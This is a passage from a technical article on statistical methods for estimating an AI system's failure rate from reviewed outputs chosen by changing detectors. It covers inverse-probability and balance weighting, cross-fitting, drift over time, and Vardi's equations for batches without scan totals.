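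They added the components one at a time. The first variant used the log to narrow down the classifiers at the start, with own-batch weights. The second replaced those weights with the balance heuristic, and the third also skipped well-represented examples. For each policy, the table gives the number of datasets, out of 12, on which each addition lowered the area.

| How the log revealed labels | Balance heuristic beat own-batch weights | Skipping examples beat not skipping |
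|---|---|---|
| Same probability for all | 10 | 6 |
| Three groups | 6 | 10 |
| Uncertain examples favoured | 10 | 7 |
| Clear examples favoured | 6 | 12 |

The full algorithm beat the first variant in 40 of the 48 comparisons. The balance heuristic improved results in 32 of 48 comparisons, and skipping did so in 29 of the 36 where it could make a difference. These counts hardly support Yan and colleagues' description of the gain from the balance heuristic as the more consistent of the two. When all labels have the same probability, the second and third variants follow the same rule, so any difference between them is due to chance. On one dataset that difference was 28%, larger than most of the gains elsewhere. The experiments also did not compare fresh data with pooling, so they do not show how much is lost by keeping the segments separate.

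The follow-up, *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, does pool all rounds, and it avoids the bias differently. Its selection rule depends only on the old log's probabilities and on a schedule set in advance. If the log covers m examples and the new stream will have reached n_k by the end of round k, the rule selects an example whose logged probability was Q_0(x) when

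2 n_k > m Q_0(x).

With 6,000 logged examples and 1,000 new ones, for instance, the rule selects those that had less than a one-in-three chance of being labelled in the log. The formula doesn't use the annotator's verdicts, so every weight is known before labelling starts. The algorithm still saves labels as it learns, because when the remaining classifiers all agree on a selected example, it uses their prediction instead of asking the annotator. The example stays in the data with the same weight.

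The follow-up tested this on one synthetic dataset of 6,000 examples, with two logging policies and 16 repetitions. Test error fell faster than with the 2018 algorithm. But the new algorithm also limited large weights and penalised classifiers with noisy error estimates, so the improvement can't be credited to pooling.

A developer can't copy this rule directly, because a detector is useful because it learns from verdicts. But some parts of a selection rule need no learning, such as audit rates for different types of traffic. The developer can fix those in advance so that they don't add to the problem.

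### Three remedies compared

The simplest remedy is to use own-batch weights. They stay unbiased and need no re-scoring, so memorised scores can't affect them, but the standard error is 12.1% instead of 6.8%.

Data splitting keeps the balance heuristic but changes the data used to train the detectors. Cornuet and colleagues mention a version that uses a separate series of draws only to tune the densities. They call it artificial, but it is quite natural for a developer. Before any review, the developer assigns each scanned output at random to a training half or an estimation half. The developer then trains new detectors only on the training half and computes the failure rate only from the estimation half. Given the training half, every rule is fixed and doesn't depend on the estimation half, so the original proof holds.

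In the running example, the developer needs to split only batch 1, because no detector has yet learned from batch 2. Dropping the training half of batch 1 from the estimate raises the standard error from 6.8% to 7.8%, which is still much lower than with own-batch weighting. But version 2 would have only half as many examples to learn from, so it might be a worse detector. The developer also has to keep the estimation half out of every part of version 2's development. The dependence returns if the developer uses that half to choose version 2's threshold, or reads its failures and then rewrites the detector's prompt.

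The third remedy uses all the data for both purposes. The developer divides batch 1 into, say, five parts and trains five copies of version 2, leaving a different part out each time. Each output in batch 1 then gets its score from the copy that was not trained on it. Statisticians call this *cross-fitting*, and Kallus and colleagues used the same method for their predictions of failure. Outputs from the same conversation should stay in the same part, because a copy trained on half a conversation may recognise the other half.

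Cross-fitting removes the memorised scores and nearly all of the bias. In the two-round example, a copy of the second rule that ignored the first output would always have a review probability of 1/2, so a failure found in round 1 would add 1 instead of 2/3. The average estimate becomes p + p²/12, which is 0.8% too high at p = 0.1 instead of 16% too low. The remaining error arises because the real second rule, not the copy, determined what was reviewed in round 2, so the two rounds' shares no longer add up to exactly 1.

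The next table uses the earlier variation in which training on one audited failure makes version 2 flag all kind D failures. The standard errors come from the original running example.

| Method | Average kind D total (correct: 192) | Standard error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance heuristic, no remedy | 156 | 6.8% | None |
| Own-batch weighting | 192 | 12.1% | Less precision |
| Data splitting | 192 | 7.8% | Half of batch 1 for training |
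| Cross-fitting with five copies | 200 | About 6.8% | Five extra detectors |

The five copies overshoot slightly because each learns from only 80% of batch 1, which makes it less likely than version 2 to have seen a kind D failure. Training a separate copy for every output would bring the average back to 192, but it would take 2,980 copies. Even five may be too many if the detector is a large language model that takes days to fine-tune, and every later version would need its own set.

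Data splitting is probably the best default for a developer who can plan ahead, but it doesn't help once the whole pool has been used for training. In that case, cross-fitting is worth the effort if the detector takes little compute to train, and own-batch weighting is the safe choice if it doesn't. Comparing the balance and own-batch estimates is also useful, since a much lower balance estimate may be a sign of memorised scores.

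### Confidence intervals after adaptive collection

An estimate can be right on average and still have a misleading confidence interval. The usual interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, assumes that repeated estimates would follow a normal distribution. Hadad and colleagues describe a simple trial of two equally good treatments where this assumption fails. In the first half of the trial, each patient has an even chance of getting either treatment. In the second half, 90% of patients get whichever treatment looks better.

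The plain average for a treatment is too low, because a treatment that has bad luck early gets fewer patients later and less chance to recover. Weighting each result by the inverse of the probability of assigning that treatment at the time removes this bias. But the weighted estimate is precise if the treatment did well early on and imprecise if it did badly, so its distribution is a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one. Hadad and colleagues simulated trials with a million patients, and the distribution was still not normal.

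Own-batch weighting has the same problem in the variation with kind D. If batch 1's audit finds a kind D failure, version 2 flags the other kind D failures, and they add about 96 to the variance of batch 2's weighted total. If the audit finds none, they add about 9,600. An interval based on the average of these two amounts would be too wide in the first case and too narrow in the second.

Hadad and colleagues correct for this with a second set of weights, which depend only on earlier data. In the simplest version, each term's weight is proportional to the square root of its selection probability, so every term adds about the same variance whatever happened before. The weighted average has a small bias that disappears as the data grow. In simulations with three treatments and 100,000 repetitions, the confidence intervals had roughly the right coverage, even for a treatment with only about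 50 observations.

A detector's rule depends on the content of each output, which makes the variance harder to predict. Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, solve this problem for rules that depend on an item's features. They divide each term by an estimate of its standard deviation, which they get by reweighting earlier observations to resemble what the current rule would select. On 57 public datasets, theirs was the only method tested whose intervals had correct coverage. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) extends the weights of Hadad and colleagues to the same setting. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) uses the square roots of the usual importance weights. The aim is uniformly valid intervals, meaning that a single sample size is large enough to make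 them reliable for every population.

The guarantees require that selection probabilities don't shrink too fast. Bibaut and colleagues require the lowest probability at step t to fall no faster than 1/√t. A random audit at a constant 1% meets this condition, but a developer who halves the audit rate with every new detector could eventually violate it.

Research from 2026 mostly extends these results. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes weighting by each step's own probability as standard for adaptive designs. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) derives intervals for how much a new policy improves on a baseline. The derivation again relies on the current rule being fixed once the past is known. *Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands* (2026) covers a wide range of quantities and ways of adapting,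 but it assumes the selection rules are known and leaves estimated rules as an open question.

*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) warns that common adaptive algorithms may never settle if their model of the outcomes is wrong. In its examples, some keep oscillating and others reach different results on different runs, and either behaviour can make the intervals invalid. A detector retrained on the failures it found could behave similarly, specialising in kind B in one repetition and kind C in another, depending on what the first few reviews found.

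Data splitting avoids most of these complications. Once the rules have been fixed using the training half, the outputs in the estimation half are independent of one another, and the ordinary standard error of the balance heuristic is valid. But neither splitting nor the newer methods can make up for a shortage of failures, such as the two or so of kind D that the audits find.

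## When failures change while the detector changes

During a collection that lasts months, the AI system's failures change because the developer updates the system, people find new uses for it, or the definition of a failure changes. Training a new detector on the pool changes only which outputs experts see, but changes in the failures break the balance heuristic's assumption that every detector version scanned the same population. Own-batch weighting still works, because it estimates each period's failure rate separately and averages the results.

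### What a change does to each estimate

Suppose kind C's outputs are all harmless in period 1, when version 1 is in use, but 20% of them are failures in period 2. The other kinds stay as they were. The system then produces 696 failures per 100,000 outputs in period 1 and 1,096 in period 2, so the true average is 0.896%.

| Kind | True total | Own-batch total | Balance total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 |
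| B | 200 | 200 | 101 × 1.98 = 200 |
| C | 400 | 0 × 100 + 400 × 1 = 400 | 400 × 1.98 = 792 |
| D | 192 | 192 | 1.92 × 100 = 192 |
| All | 1,792 | 1,792 | 2,184 |
| Failure rate | 0.896% | 0.896% | 1.092% |

The balance estimate is almost the 1.096% of the original example, as if the new failures had been there from the start. The weight of 1.98 counts each kind C failure about twice, to account for one that version 1 let through, but here version 1 let none through. If kind C's failures had instead disappeared after period 1, the true average would again be 0.896%, but the balance heuristic would return 0.700%, because the pool would contain only the four kind C failures that version 1's audit found.

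To see where the bias comes from, write p_k(x) for the share of outputs like x in period k and m_k(x) for their chance of failure. On average, the balance heuristic gives

Σ_x Σ_k ω_k(x) · p_k(x) m_k(x), with ω_k(x) = N_k π_k(x) / Σ_j N_j π_j(x)

while the true average has N_k / N in place of ω_k(x). For kind C, ω_k(x) is about 1% in period 1 and 99% in period 2, so the estimate describes period 2 almost exclusively. For kinds A and D it is one half in each period, which is correct. Kind D's failures could double in period 2 and the balance heuristic would still be right on average. A change in the failures causes bias only where the selection rule changed as well.

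A developer often wants the current failure rate rather than an average over the past. Own-batch weighting gives the current rate as its separate estimate for period 2, which is 1.096%. The balance heuristic's estimate of 1.092% is close to that only by luck. If the new failures had been of kind B, the balance heuristic would have returned 0.997%, close to period 1's rate of 0.996%, because version 1 is the one that flags kind B.

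### Testing whether the population changed

Checks that ignore the experts' verdicts can miss this kind of change. The balance weights of all reviewed outputs still add up to 200,000, because kind C's outputs are as common as before. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) measures how the mix of Belgian card transactions shifted between March and May 2015, so that a bank can notice a change before its fraud detector makes more errors. That approach would help a developer whose users had started asking for different things, but it would not detect the change here, because the requests stayed the same and only began to produce failures.

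After re-scoring, the developer can group the reviewed outputs by which versions flag them and compare the batches within each group. Among outputs that only version 2 flags, experts find 400 failures in the 2,000 from batch 2 and none in the 20 from batch 1's audit. If a fifth of such outputs had always been failures, the audit would have found none only about one time in fifty-five.

If the developer has good evidence that one group changed, they can use own-batch weights for that group and balance weights for the rest. In this example, that gives a standard error of 8.1% of the true rate, compared with 9.8% for own-batch weights throughout. The evidence should include something besides an audit that found nothing, such as a system update on a known date. A developer who switches weights whenever an audit finds nothing will underestimate the failure rate, because some audits find nothing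 by chance.

### A jump in flagged failures

Flagged failures rose from 600 in period 1 to 900 in period 2, as in the original example, where the system never changed. Here the system's failures rose by 57%, but version 1 doesn't flag kind C, so it would have counted 600 either way. A 50% rise in flagged failures is therefore compatible with both a stable system and one that got much worse.

Published counts of flagged cases have the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material or child endangerment to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026, up 69% from the 75,027 it had listed for the first half of 2025. OpenAI explained that the 2025 count includes supplemental reports and can include several reports about one user or one piece of content. The news site TechStory reported that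 an OpenAI spokesperson had attributed an earlier rise partly to investment in review capacity. TechStory also pointed to new image-upload features and rapid growth in users. Readers can't tell from the totals alone how much of the 69% increase came from more abuse.

Running both detector versions on the same traffic, called *dual running*, can separate the effect of changing the detector from a change in the failures themselves. The table gives the failures experts would find if they reviewed every flag.

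| Detector | Period 1 traffic | Period 2 traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Version 2, if the system never changed | 900 | 900 |
| Version 2, if kind C's failures are new | 500 | 900 |

Only running version 2 on period 1 traffic shows whether kind C's failures are new. Many developers would instead keep version 1 running for a while after version 2 replaces it. On period 2 traffic, version 1 finds 600 failures and version 2 finds 900, whether or not kind C's failures are new. The developer would correctly conclude that version 2 finds more failures in current traffic, but might wrongly conclude that nothing else had changed.

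The developer can do that by running version 2 on an archive of outputs from period 1, leaving out any used to train version 2. Version 2 would flag 2,000 outputs that version 1 hadn't, and experts could read a random 100 of them. They would find 20 failures on average if kind C had always failed at its current rate, and none if the failures are new. Without an archive, the developer has to start running version 2 before retiring version 1 and hope that the system doesn't change before the overlap begins. Releasing new systems and new detectors on different days also helps.

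A random audit gives the same answer less precisely. The own-batch estimates for the two periods differ by 0.40 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.18 points, so the developer would have moderate evidence of a change without running any detector twice.

### Changed definitions and relabelling

The same numbers would arise if kind C's outputs had never changed and the developer had broadened the definition of a failure between the periods. The experts would have called those outputs harmless in period 1 and failures in period 2. The developer can correct for this change by asking experts to read batch 1 again under the new definition. They would find four failures among the 20 kind C outputs from the audit, and both estimators would again return 1.096%. The weights would stay the same, since an inclusion probability doesn't depend on the verdict.

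If the definition of failure narrows, the experts need to reread only the outputs they had called failures, about 601 in batch 1. If it broadens, they have to reread the roughly 2,379 outputs they had called harmless. A dataset that keeps only confirmed failures can't be relabelled for a broader definition, so the developer should store the harmless outputs too.

Dobi and colleagues label each item under the policy in force that day and save the versions of the policy, prompt and labelling model with the result. Pinterest then periodically relabels old samples to keep the series comparable. It can do this cheaply because a language model does most of the labelling, but replacing that model can itself shift the verdicts. Human verdicts are no more stable, since reviewers often disagree. In OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, clinicians rating the same responses agreed only 71% to 77%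 of the time. If a developer has a new group of experts relabel only old outputs under a new definition, the verdicts will reflect both the change of definition and the change of experts. Mixing in recent outputs, without telling the experts which are which, makes it easier to separate the two effects.

Relabelling old data cannot correct for a change in what people had to report. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* attributes a change in reports of child sex trafficking to a new US law, the REPORT Act, and considers the later figures more realistic. Online platforms sent 8,480 such reports in 2023, the year before the law. Any cases they did not report that year are missing from the data, so relabelling cannot add them to the total.

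### Fresh samples every day

Pinterest avoids the question of whether old and new periods are alike by drawing a new sample each day and applying inverse-probability weights to that sample alone. As Dobi and colleagues describe it, an item's chance of selection in each draw is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The calculation uses only data from the same day, so nothing has to stay constant from one day to the next. Each policy typically gets 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. In three policy areas, using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times more common in the sample than sampling by views alone would have. The system can then detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% of the average level.

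When Pinterest updates the model behind the risk score, it computes the day's estimate with both the old and the new scores, and sometimes also with no score. The estimates should agree within their statistical uncertainty because they describe the same views, and a disagreement would point to a mistake in the selection probabilities. This is dual running with weighted estimates instead of flagged counts. In production, the updates have modestly changed the width of the intervals but haven't shifted the level of the estimates.

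Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk score getting worse. They created 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, and drew 500 samples of 10,000 items each. They then made the scores of violations and harmless items overlap more, without changing the labels or views.

| Risk score | Bias | Interval width | Violations in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.2% | 1.00 | 1.9% |
| Moderately degraded | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% |
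| Severely degraded | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% |

The bias stayed under 0.3% of the true rate, which is within the noise of the simulation. The intervals widened by 27% and 63% because the samples contained fewer violations. A standard measure of effective sample size barely changed, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations found.

The protection has limits. When Dobi and colleagues made selection depend on the fourth power of the score, a few items with huge weights dominated the estimates. The intervals were 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, and the average estimate was 7.5% too high. Fresh samples also don't remove labelling errors. Pinterest finds that day-to-day movement in many policy areas comes less from sampling than from labelling decisions and changes in what people post. When an alert fires, the system relabels the same items, and experts check the violations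 that most influenced the estimate before anyone treats the change as real.

A developer who has the resources to collect fresh samples has a strong reason to do so instead of pooling old ones, because the result doesn't depend on any earlier detector.

### Failures too rare for one period

Some failures are too rare for this to work. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random daily sample of 10,000 messages would contain one such message on average. If guided selection made them 11 times more common in the sample, it would contain eleven, and the standard error of the daily estimate would still be at least 30% of the rate. Pinterest pools data on its rarest policy violations over a week. Doing the same here would reduce the standard error to 11% of the rate at best. A developer whose experts read a few thousand outputs per detector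 version may need to pool many months of data, and the population can change during that time.

The risk depends on how fast the failure rate changes. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, studied this for recommendation systems, weighting each logged choice by its own probability, as own-batch weighting does. If the true value changes by at most k per step, the average over the last τ steps differs from the current value by at most k(τ − 1)/2. The variance of that average falls in proportion to 1/τ, so a longer window gives an estimate that is less noisy but more out of date.

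If the failure rate drifts by up to 5% of its value per batch, the formula gives a best window of three batches for batches like batch 2, which have a standard error of 13.1% each. The combined error from bias and chance is then at most about 9%. For kind D alone, where a single batch has a standard error of about 100%, the best window is ten batches, and the error falls to about 39%. The developer should therefore accept older data for rarer failures. Pooling two equal batches would slightly reduce the typical error for kind D even if its failures had been twice as common in the older batch.

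In simulations built from music-listening data, the windows of Jagerman and colleagues, and a variant that gradually discounts old data, cut the mean squared error by about three quarters when preferences drifted slowly and by about three fifths when they changed abruptly. When preferences stayed the same, the two methods raised the error by 8% to 40%. On a second dataset, of bookmarked websites, they raised it to two to three times the error from using all the data. But Jagerman and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest error, which requires knowing the true values being estimated. A developer would have to guess the speed of change from the same scarce failures.

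Windows also make confidence intervals less reliable. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, tested windows on film ratings divided into 60-day periods. Adding even one earlier period to the current data made the confidence intervals miss the true value too often. Their alternative, like the estimator of Kallus and colleagues, makes predictions from old data and corrects them with a fresh sample, so wrong predictions cause no bias. In a version that also refits the predictions to the fresh data, wrong predictions cause very little bias. That version gave the narrowest confidence intervals among the methods with adequate coverage.

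But predictions again help little when failures are rare. In the running example, even perfect predictions would lower the standard error for period 2 only from 13.1% to 12.7%, so the developer still has to choose between a noisy estimate from one period and the risk of pooling several.

Pooling only similar periods can reduce that risk. In *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization*, Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021) look for points where the average outcome jumps, and estimate each stretch between them separately. The estimates are unbiased if those points are correct, and the error is bounded if they are only slightly off. But the method compares raw outcomes collected under one unchanging rule. If it were applied to flagged failures, it would find a jump at every new detector release, so the developer would have to use weighted estimates instead. The guarantee is also impractical for rare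 failures, because it would require more than ten million labelled outputs on each side of the change to detect a rise of 0.4 percentage points.

Known dates of change are more useful than detected ones. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) predict outcomes in a future period using data from past times with the same features, such as the day of the week or the season. Any remaining differences between the matched times cause bias unless a model of the outcomes corrects it. A developer could match on the AI system's version, pooling only batches collected while that version was in use, even if the detector changed several times. This is probably the most sensible boundary for many developers, though users' behaviour can still change while a version is in use.

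### Separate models for fraud alerts

Banks face a related choice when they train a detector on old and new verdicts. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues studied more than 75 million online card transactions from three years, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They assumed in their experiments that investigators could check 100 suspicious cards a day and return verdicts at once. All other transactions were labeled a week or more later, after customers had had time to dispute them, and undisputed ones counted as genuine. The investigators' verdicts were therefore more recent than the delayed labels, but they covered a small, heavily selected share of transactions, whereas the delayed labels covered nearly all of them.

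Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on investigators' recent verdicts and another on delayed labels, then averaged their scores. On both of their datasets, the averaged model had higher precision (the share of alerts that were fraudulent) than a single model trained on the pooled data. Even the model trained only on verdicts had higher precision than the pooled one, because delayed labels vastly outnumbered recent verdicts in the pool. To test adaptation, they joined transactions from two non-consecutive months so that the data changed abruptly in the middle. The averaged model's precision fell by 7.7%, compared with 12.5% for a model trained only on delayed labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same combination and calls the model trained on recent verdicts very important for handling change.

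These results about finding fraud don't show that pooled data give a worse estimate of how common fraud is. The model trained only on investigators' verdicts was by far the worst at ranking all transactions, most of which look nothing like those that trigger alerts. A developer can reasonably train the next detector mostly on recent failures and still use older batches to estimate the failure rate.

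Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried inverse-probability weights on the investigators' verdicts, and the alerts became less precise. The weights reduced the influence of the transactions most likely to be fraudulent, which were the ones the model most needed to learn from. Weighting did improve the model when the researchers instead selected training transactions at random from those above €500. In a failure-rate estimate, the weights are meant to reduce the influence of heavily selected cases. But the investigators had no random audit, so even correct weights could not have made their verdicts represent all transactions. The bank could rely on customers to eventually report much of the fraud it missed. Few users report an AI system's failures so reliably, and many failures have no victim who would notice.

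## Batches with a known rule but no record of how much was scanned

Developers often keep the reviewed outputs, the detector and the threshold but lose the scan totals, because nobody stores the outputs that the detector did not flag. Without those totals, neither own-batch weighting nor the balance heuristic can produce a failure rate. If two batches overlap, meaning both rules could have flagged some of the same outputs, the developer can work out the relative sizes of the scans from the reviewed outputs. Vardi (1985), in *Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models*, showed how to do this for any number of batches.

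### One detector and two thresholds

Suppose a developer runs a detector with a threshold of 0.8 and keeps the 300 outputs it flags. The developer then lowers the threshold to 0.6 and keeps another 1,000 flagged outputs, of which 400 score at least 0.8. Nobody does an audit or records how many outputs the detector scanned either time.

Each batch contains every output from its scan that scored at least 0.8, which is 300 outputs in the first batch and 400 in the second. If such outputs were equally common in both periods, the first scan was 0.75 times the size of the second. The second scan covered 1,000 outputs scoring at least 0.6, so the first would have covered about 750 outputs in that range, although the developer kept only 300.

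These two numbers determine the balance weights. An output scoring at least 0.8 could have entered the pool through either scan, so its weight is proportional to 1/1,750. An output scoring between the thresholds could have entered only through the second scan, so its weight is proportional to 1/1,000.

The pool holds 700 outputs that reach 0.8 and 600 between the thresholds. Suppose experts find 210 failures in the first group (30%) and 60 in the second (10%). The weighted failure rate among outputs scoring at least 0.6 is

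210 / 1,750 + 60 / 1,000 = 18%,

compared with 20.8% in the unweighted pool. The weights imply that 700 / 1,750, or 40%, of these outputs reach 0.8, which is simply the share in the second batch. The first batch adds nothing to that figure, but it supplies 300 of the 700 verdicts behind the 30%.

The ratio of 0.75 has a standard error of about 8%, because it is calculated from counts of 300 and 400. It is also valid only if the population stayed the same. If the two scans were equally large but high-scoring outputs were 25% rarer in the first period, the developer would see the same counts. Comparing the scores above 0.8 in the two batches would reveal some changes in the population, but not one that made all high-scoring outputs rarer by the same proportion.

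### Vardi's equations

As before, the n_k reviewed outputs in batch k have the density

q_k(x) = π_k(x) p(x) / c_k.

In Vardi's model, the developer knows the rule π_k but not the population density p or the constant c_k, the share of scanned outputs that experts reviewed. The number reviewed, n_k, is about N_k c_k, where N_k is the number scanned, so without a record of N_k the developer can't estimate c_k from n_k.

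Each constant is the average of its rule over the population:

c_j = Σ_x π_j(x) p(x).

To use this formula, the developer needs an estimate of p, which the balance weights can supply. Divided by N, and with n_k / c_k in place of the missing N_k, the balance weight is

v(x) = 1 / Σ_k (n_k / c_k) π_k(x).

The weights of all pooled outputs like x add up to p(x) on average, by the same proof as for the balance heuristic. Using these weights instead of p(x) in the formula for c_j gives one equation for each batch:

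c_j = Σ_i π_j(x_i) / Σ_k (n_k / c_k) π_k(x_i)

where i runs over all reviewed outputs in the pool.

The equations are easier to interpret after multiplying both sides by n_j / c_j:

n_j = Σ_i [ (n_j / c_j) π_j(x_i) / Σ_k (n_k / c_k) π_k(x_i) ].

The fraction in brackets is the chance that a pooled output like x_i came from batch j. These chances have to add up to the number of outputs that batch j actually supplied. In the example, an output between the thresholds cannot have come from batch 1, so only the 700 outputs above 0.8 count towards its total. Writing S_1 and S_2 for the sizes of the two scans, the equation for batch 1 is

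300 = 700 · S_1 / (S_1 + S_2),

which gives S_1 = 0.75 S_2, as before.

Multiplying all the constants by the same number leaves the equations true, so they determine only the ratios between constants. For K batches, there are K − 1 unknown ratios. The solution usually has no simple formula, but the developer can find it by repeated substitution:

1. Re-score the pool with every detector version to get π_k(x_i) for each output and each batch.
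2. Set every c_k to 1.
3. Put the current values into the right-hand side of the equations for c_j to get new ones.
4. Divide all the new values by that of one chosen batch, so that the scale doesn't drift.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values stop changing, then compute v(x).

With the second scan fixed at 1,000, the estimated size of the first scan in the example starts at 300, then rises to 634, 720, 742 and 748, approaching 750.

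Vardi derived the estimate by maximum likelihood, without assuming a particular shape for the population. Gill, Vardi and Wellner (1988), in *Large Sample Theory of Empirical Distributions in Biased Sampling Models*, proved that the estimate approaches the true distribution as the samples grow and is as precise as possible when they are large. Both results require the batches to overlap enough.

### What the overlap cannot recover

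The 18% in the example is the failure rate among outputs scoring at least 0.6. The pool contains no outputs below that score, so the developer cannot recover the failure rate among all outputs. The same pool could have come from a second scan of 10,000 outputs, in which case the failures scoring at least 0.6 make up 1.8% of the total, or from a scan of a million, in which case they make up 0.018%. Gill and Wellner, in the 1986 report *Large Sample Theory of Empirical Distributions in Biased Sampling Models*, prove that, in general, the size of a restricted part of a population cannot be estimated from data drawn only from that part.

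Knowing how many outputs one scan covered would be enough to convert the failure counts into rates. If a traffic log showed that the second scan covered 50,000 outputs, the first must have covered about 37,500, and failures scoring at least 0.6 would make up 0.36% of all outputs. That rate would still exclude failures scoring below 0.6.

The same limit applies to the running example without its audits. Both versions flag kind A, and each batch contains 1,000 such outputs, so the scans were equally large. Kinds B and C then get twice the weight of kind A, as they did when the developer knew the scan totals. The developer can conclude that 25% of the outputs that version 1 or version 2 flags are failures, but not that these failures make up 1.0% of all outputs.

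If the old detector still runs and the population hasn't changed, the developer can estimate the scan total without expert review. Suppose version 1 scans 10,000 new outputs and flags 200, or 2%. Batch 1 contains 2,000 flagged outputs, so the original scan covered about 100,000 outputs, with a standard error of about 7%.

A random audit makes even this unnecessary. In batch 1, experts read a random 1% of the unflagged outputs. That was 980 outputs, so there were about 98,000 unflagged outputs and 100,000 in total, with a standard error of about 3%. In Vardi's equations, the audit extends the coverage to every output, so the weights v(x) must add up to 1, which sets the scale. Losing both scan totals in the running example would raise the standard error of the failure rate only from 6.8% to about 7.1%. But the developer must have kept the harmless outputs from the audits, because the five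 or so failures from batch 1's audit don't show how many outputs the experts read.

### Batches that don't connect

A developer who lowers a threshold may want to spare experts from reading more outputs of the sort they have already seen. Suppose that, in the two-threshold example, the developer therefore kept only the 600 outputs scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 in the second batch. No output could then have entered both batches, so the equations become 300 = 300 for batch 1 and 600 = 600 for batch 2, whatever the sizes of the scans.

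The failure rate among outputs scoring at least 0.6 could now be anywhere between 10% and 30%. If the two scans were the same size, a third of these outputs would reach 0.8 and the rate would be 16.7%. If the first scan was ten times as large as the second, about 5% would reach 0.8 and the rate would be 11%. If it was a tenth as large, about 83% would reach 0.8 and the rate would be 26.7%. Clémençon and colleagues make the same point with two image collections that don't overlap. Each can be used to describe its own part of the population, but a 10:90 mix of the two fits the data as well as a 90:10 mix.

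To check for this problem with more than two batches, the developer can draw a dot for each batch and join two dots if some outputs have a chance of review under both rules. Gill and colleagues proved that the batches determine the distribution of all covered outputs if this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any dot to any other. Two batches with nothing in common can therefore be compared through a third that overlaps with both. But each link adds error. In a chain of ten batches where each overlaps only with its neighbors, if every link has the example's 8% standard error, the size of the first scan relative to the last has a standard error of about 23%.

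The batches that the developer collected must also connect. An arrow leads from batch i to batch j if rule i could have caught at least one output in batch j. Vardi proved that the equations have a unique solution exactly when following the arrows can lead from any batch to every other. In the original example, rule 2 could have caught all 300 outputs in batch 1, and rule 1 could have caught 400 of those in batch 2, so arrows run both ways. If by chance no output in batch 2 had reached 0.8, the equation for batch 1 would require S_1 / (S_1 + S_2) to equal 1, which is impossible when both scans have positive size.

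A program may not warn the developer when the batches fail to connect. For the two separate batches, the substitution method returns whatever values it starts from. Starting values of c_1 = c_2 = 1 imply that half of the outputs scoring at least 0.6 reach 0.8 and that 20% are failures, although nothing in the data supports either figure. Because checking connectivity can be laborious, Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, suggest skipping the check before computing the weights and using whichever solution the algorithm finds. That may be tolerable when training a classifier that the developer will test afterwards, but it is a poor way to estimate a failure rate. An easy test is to run the program from several starting values. If the batches connect, the weights should come out in the same proportions each time.

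If the batches don't all connect, each connected group still gives valid estimates for its own part of the population. In the example, the developer can report failure rates of 30% and 10% for the two ranges of scores.

A new sample that spans both ranges would show what share of outputs falls in each. Gill and Wellner analyze this design and find that the old batches, however large, don't make the estimated shares more precise. A random sample of 100 outputs scoring at least 0.6 would estimate the share above 0.8 with a standard error of about five percentage points. Because the two failure rates differ by 20 points, this adds only about one percentage point of error to the combined rate of 18%. The experts wouldn't need to read the new outputs, since the share depends only on the scores.

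### The same equations for combining simulations

Physicists needed these equations to combine computer simulations of molecules run under different conditions, such as several temperatures. Under each condition, they know how likely one arrangement of the atoms is relative to another, but not the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio of two such constants gives the difference in *free energy* between the conditions. That difference determines, for example, which of two states a molecule favours.

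Shirts and Chodera (2008), in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*, called their solution the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, or MBAR. It has the same form as Vardi's equations, with the known relative probabilities in place of the selection rules. Again only ratios matter, so the method gives differences in free energy but not absolute values. They report that repeated substitution converges from any starting point. They also describe Newton–Raphson, which is faster but sometimes fails.

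They applied MBAR to laboratory recordings of a folded strand of DNA pulled with 16 different constant forces. They wanted the strand's energy at each length under one of these forces, but the strand rarely took some lengths at that force. Combining all 16 recordings made the error bars for those lengths more than ten times smaller than using only the recording at that force.

Statisticians had also reached the formula by several routes. Kong, McCullagh and colleagues (2003), in *A Theory of Statistical Models for Monte Carlo Integration*, attribute it to Vardi and to Lindsay for biased samples, and to Geyer and to Meng and Wong for simulations. They treat the problem as maximum likelihood estimation and show that recording which simulation produced each draw adds no information once the number of draws from each simulation is known. The developer can therefore do without the batch labels,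 as with the balance heuristic, but here the batch sizes must be known. Tan's *On a Likelihood Approach for Monte Carlo Integration* shows that this method achieves the lowest large-sample variance possible with estimating equations.

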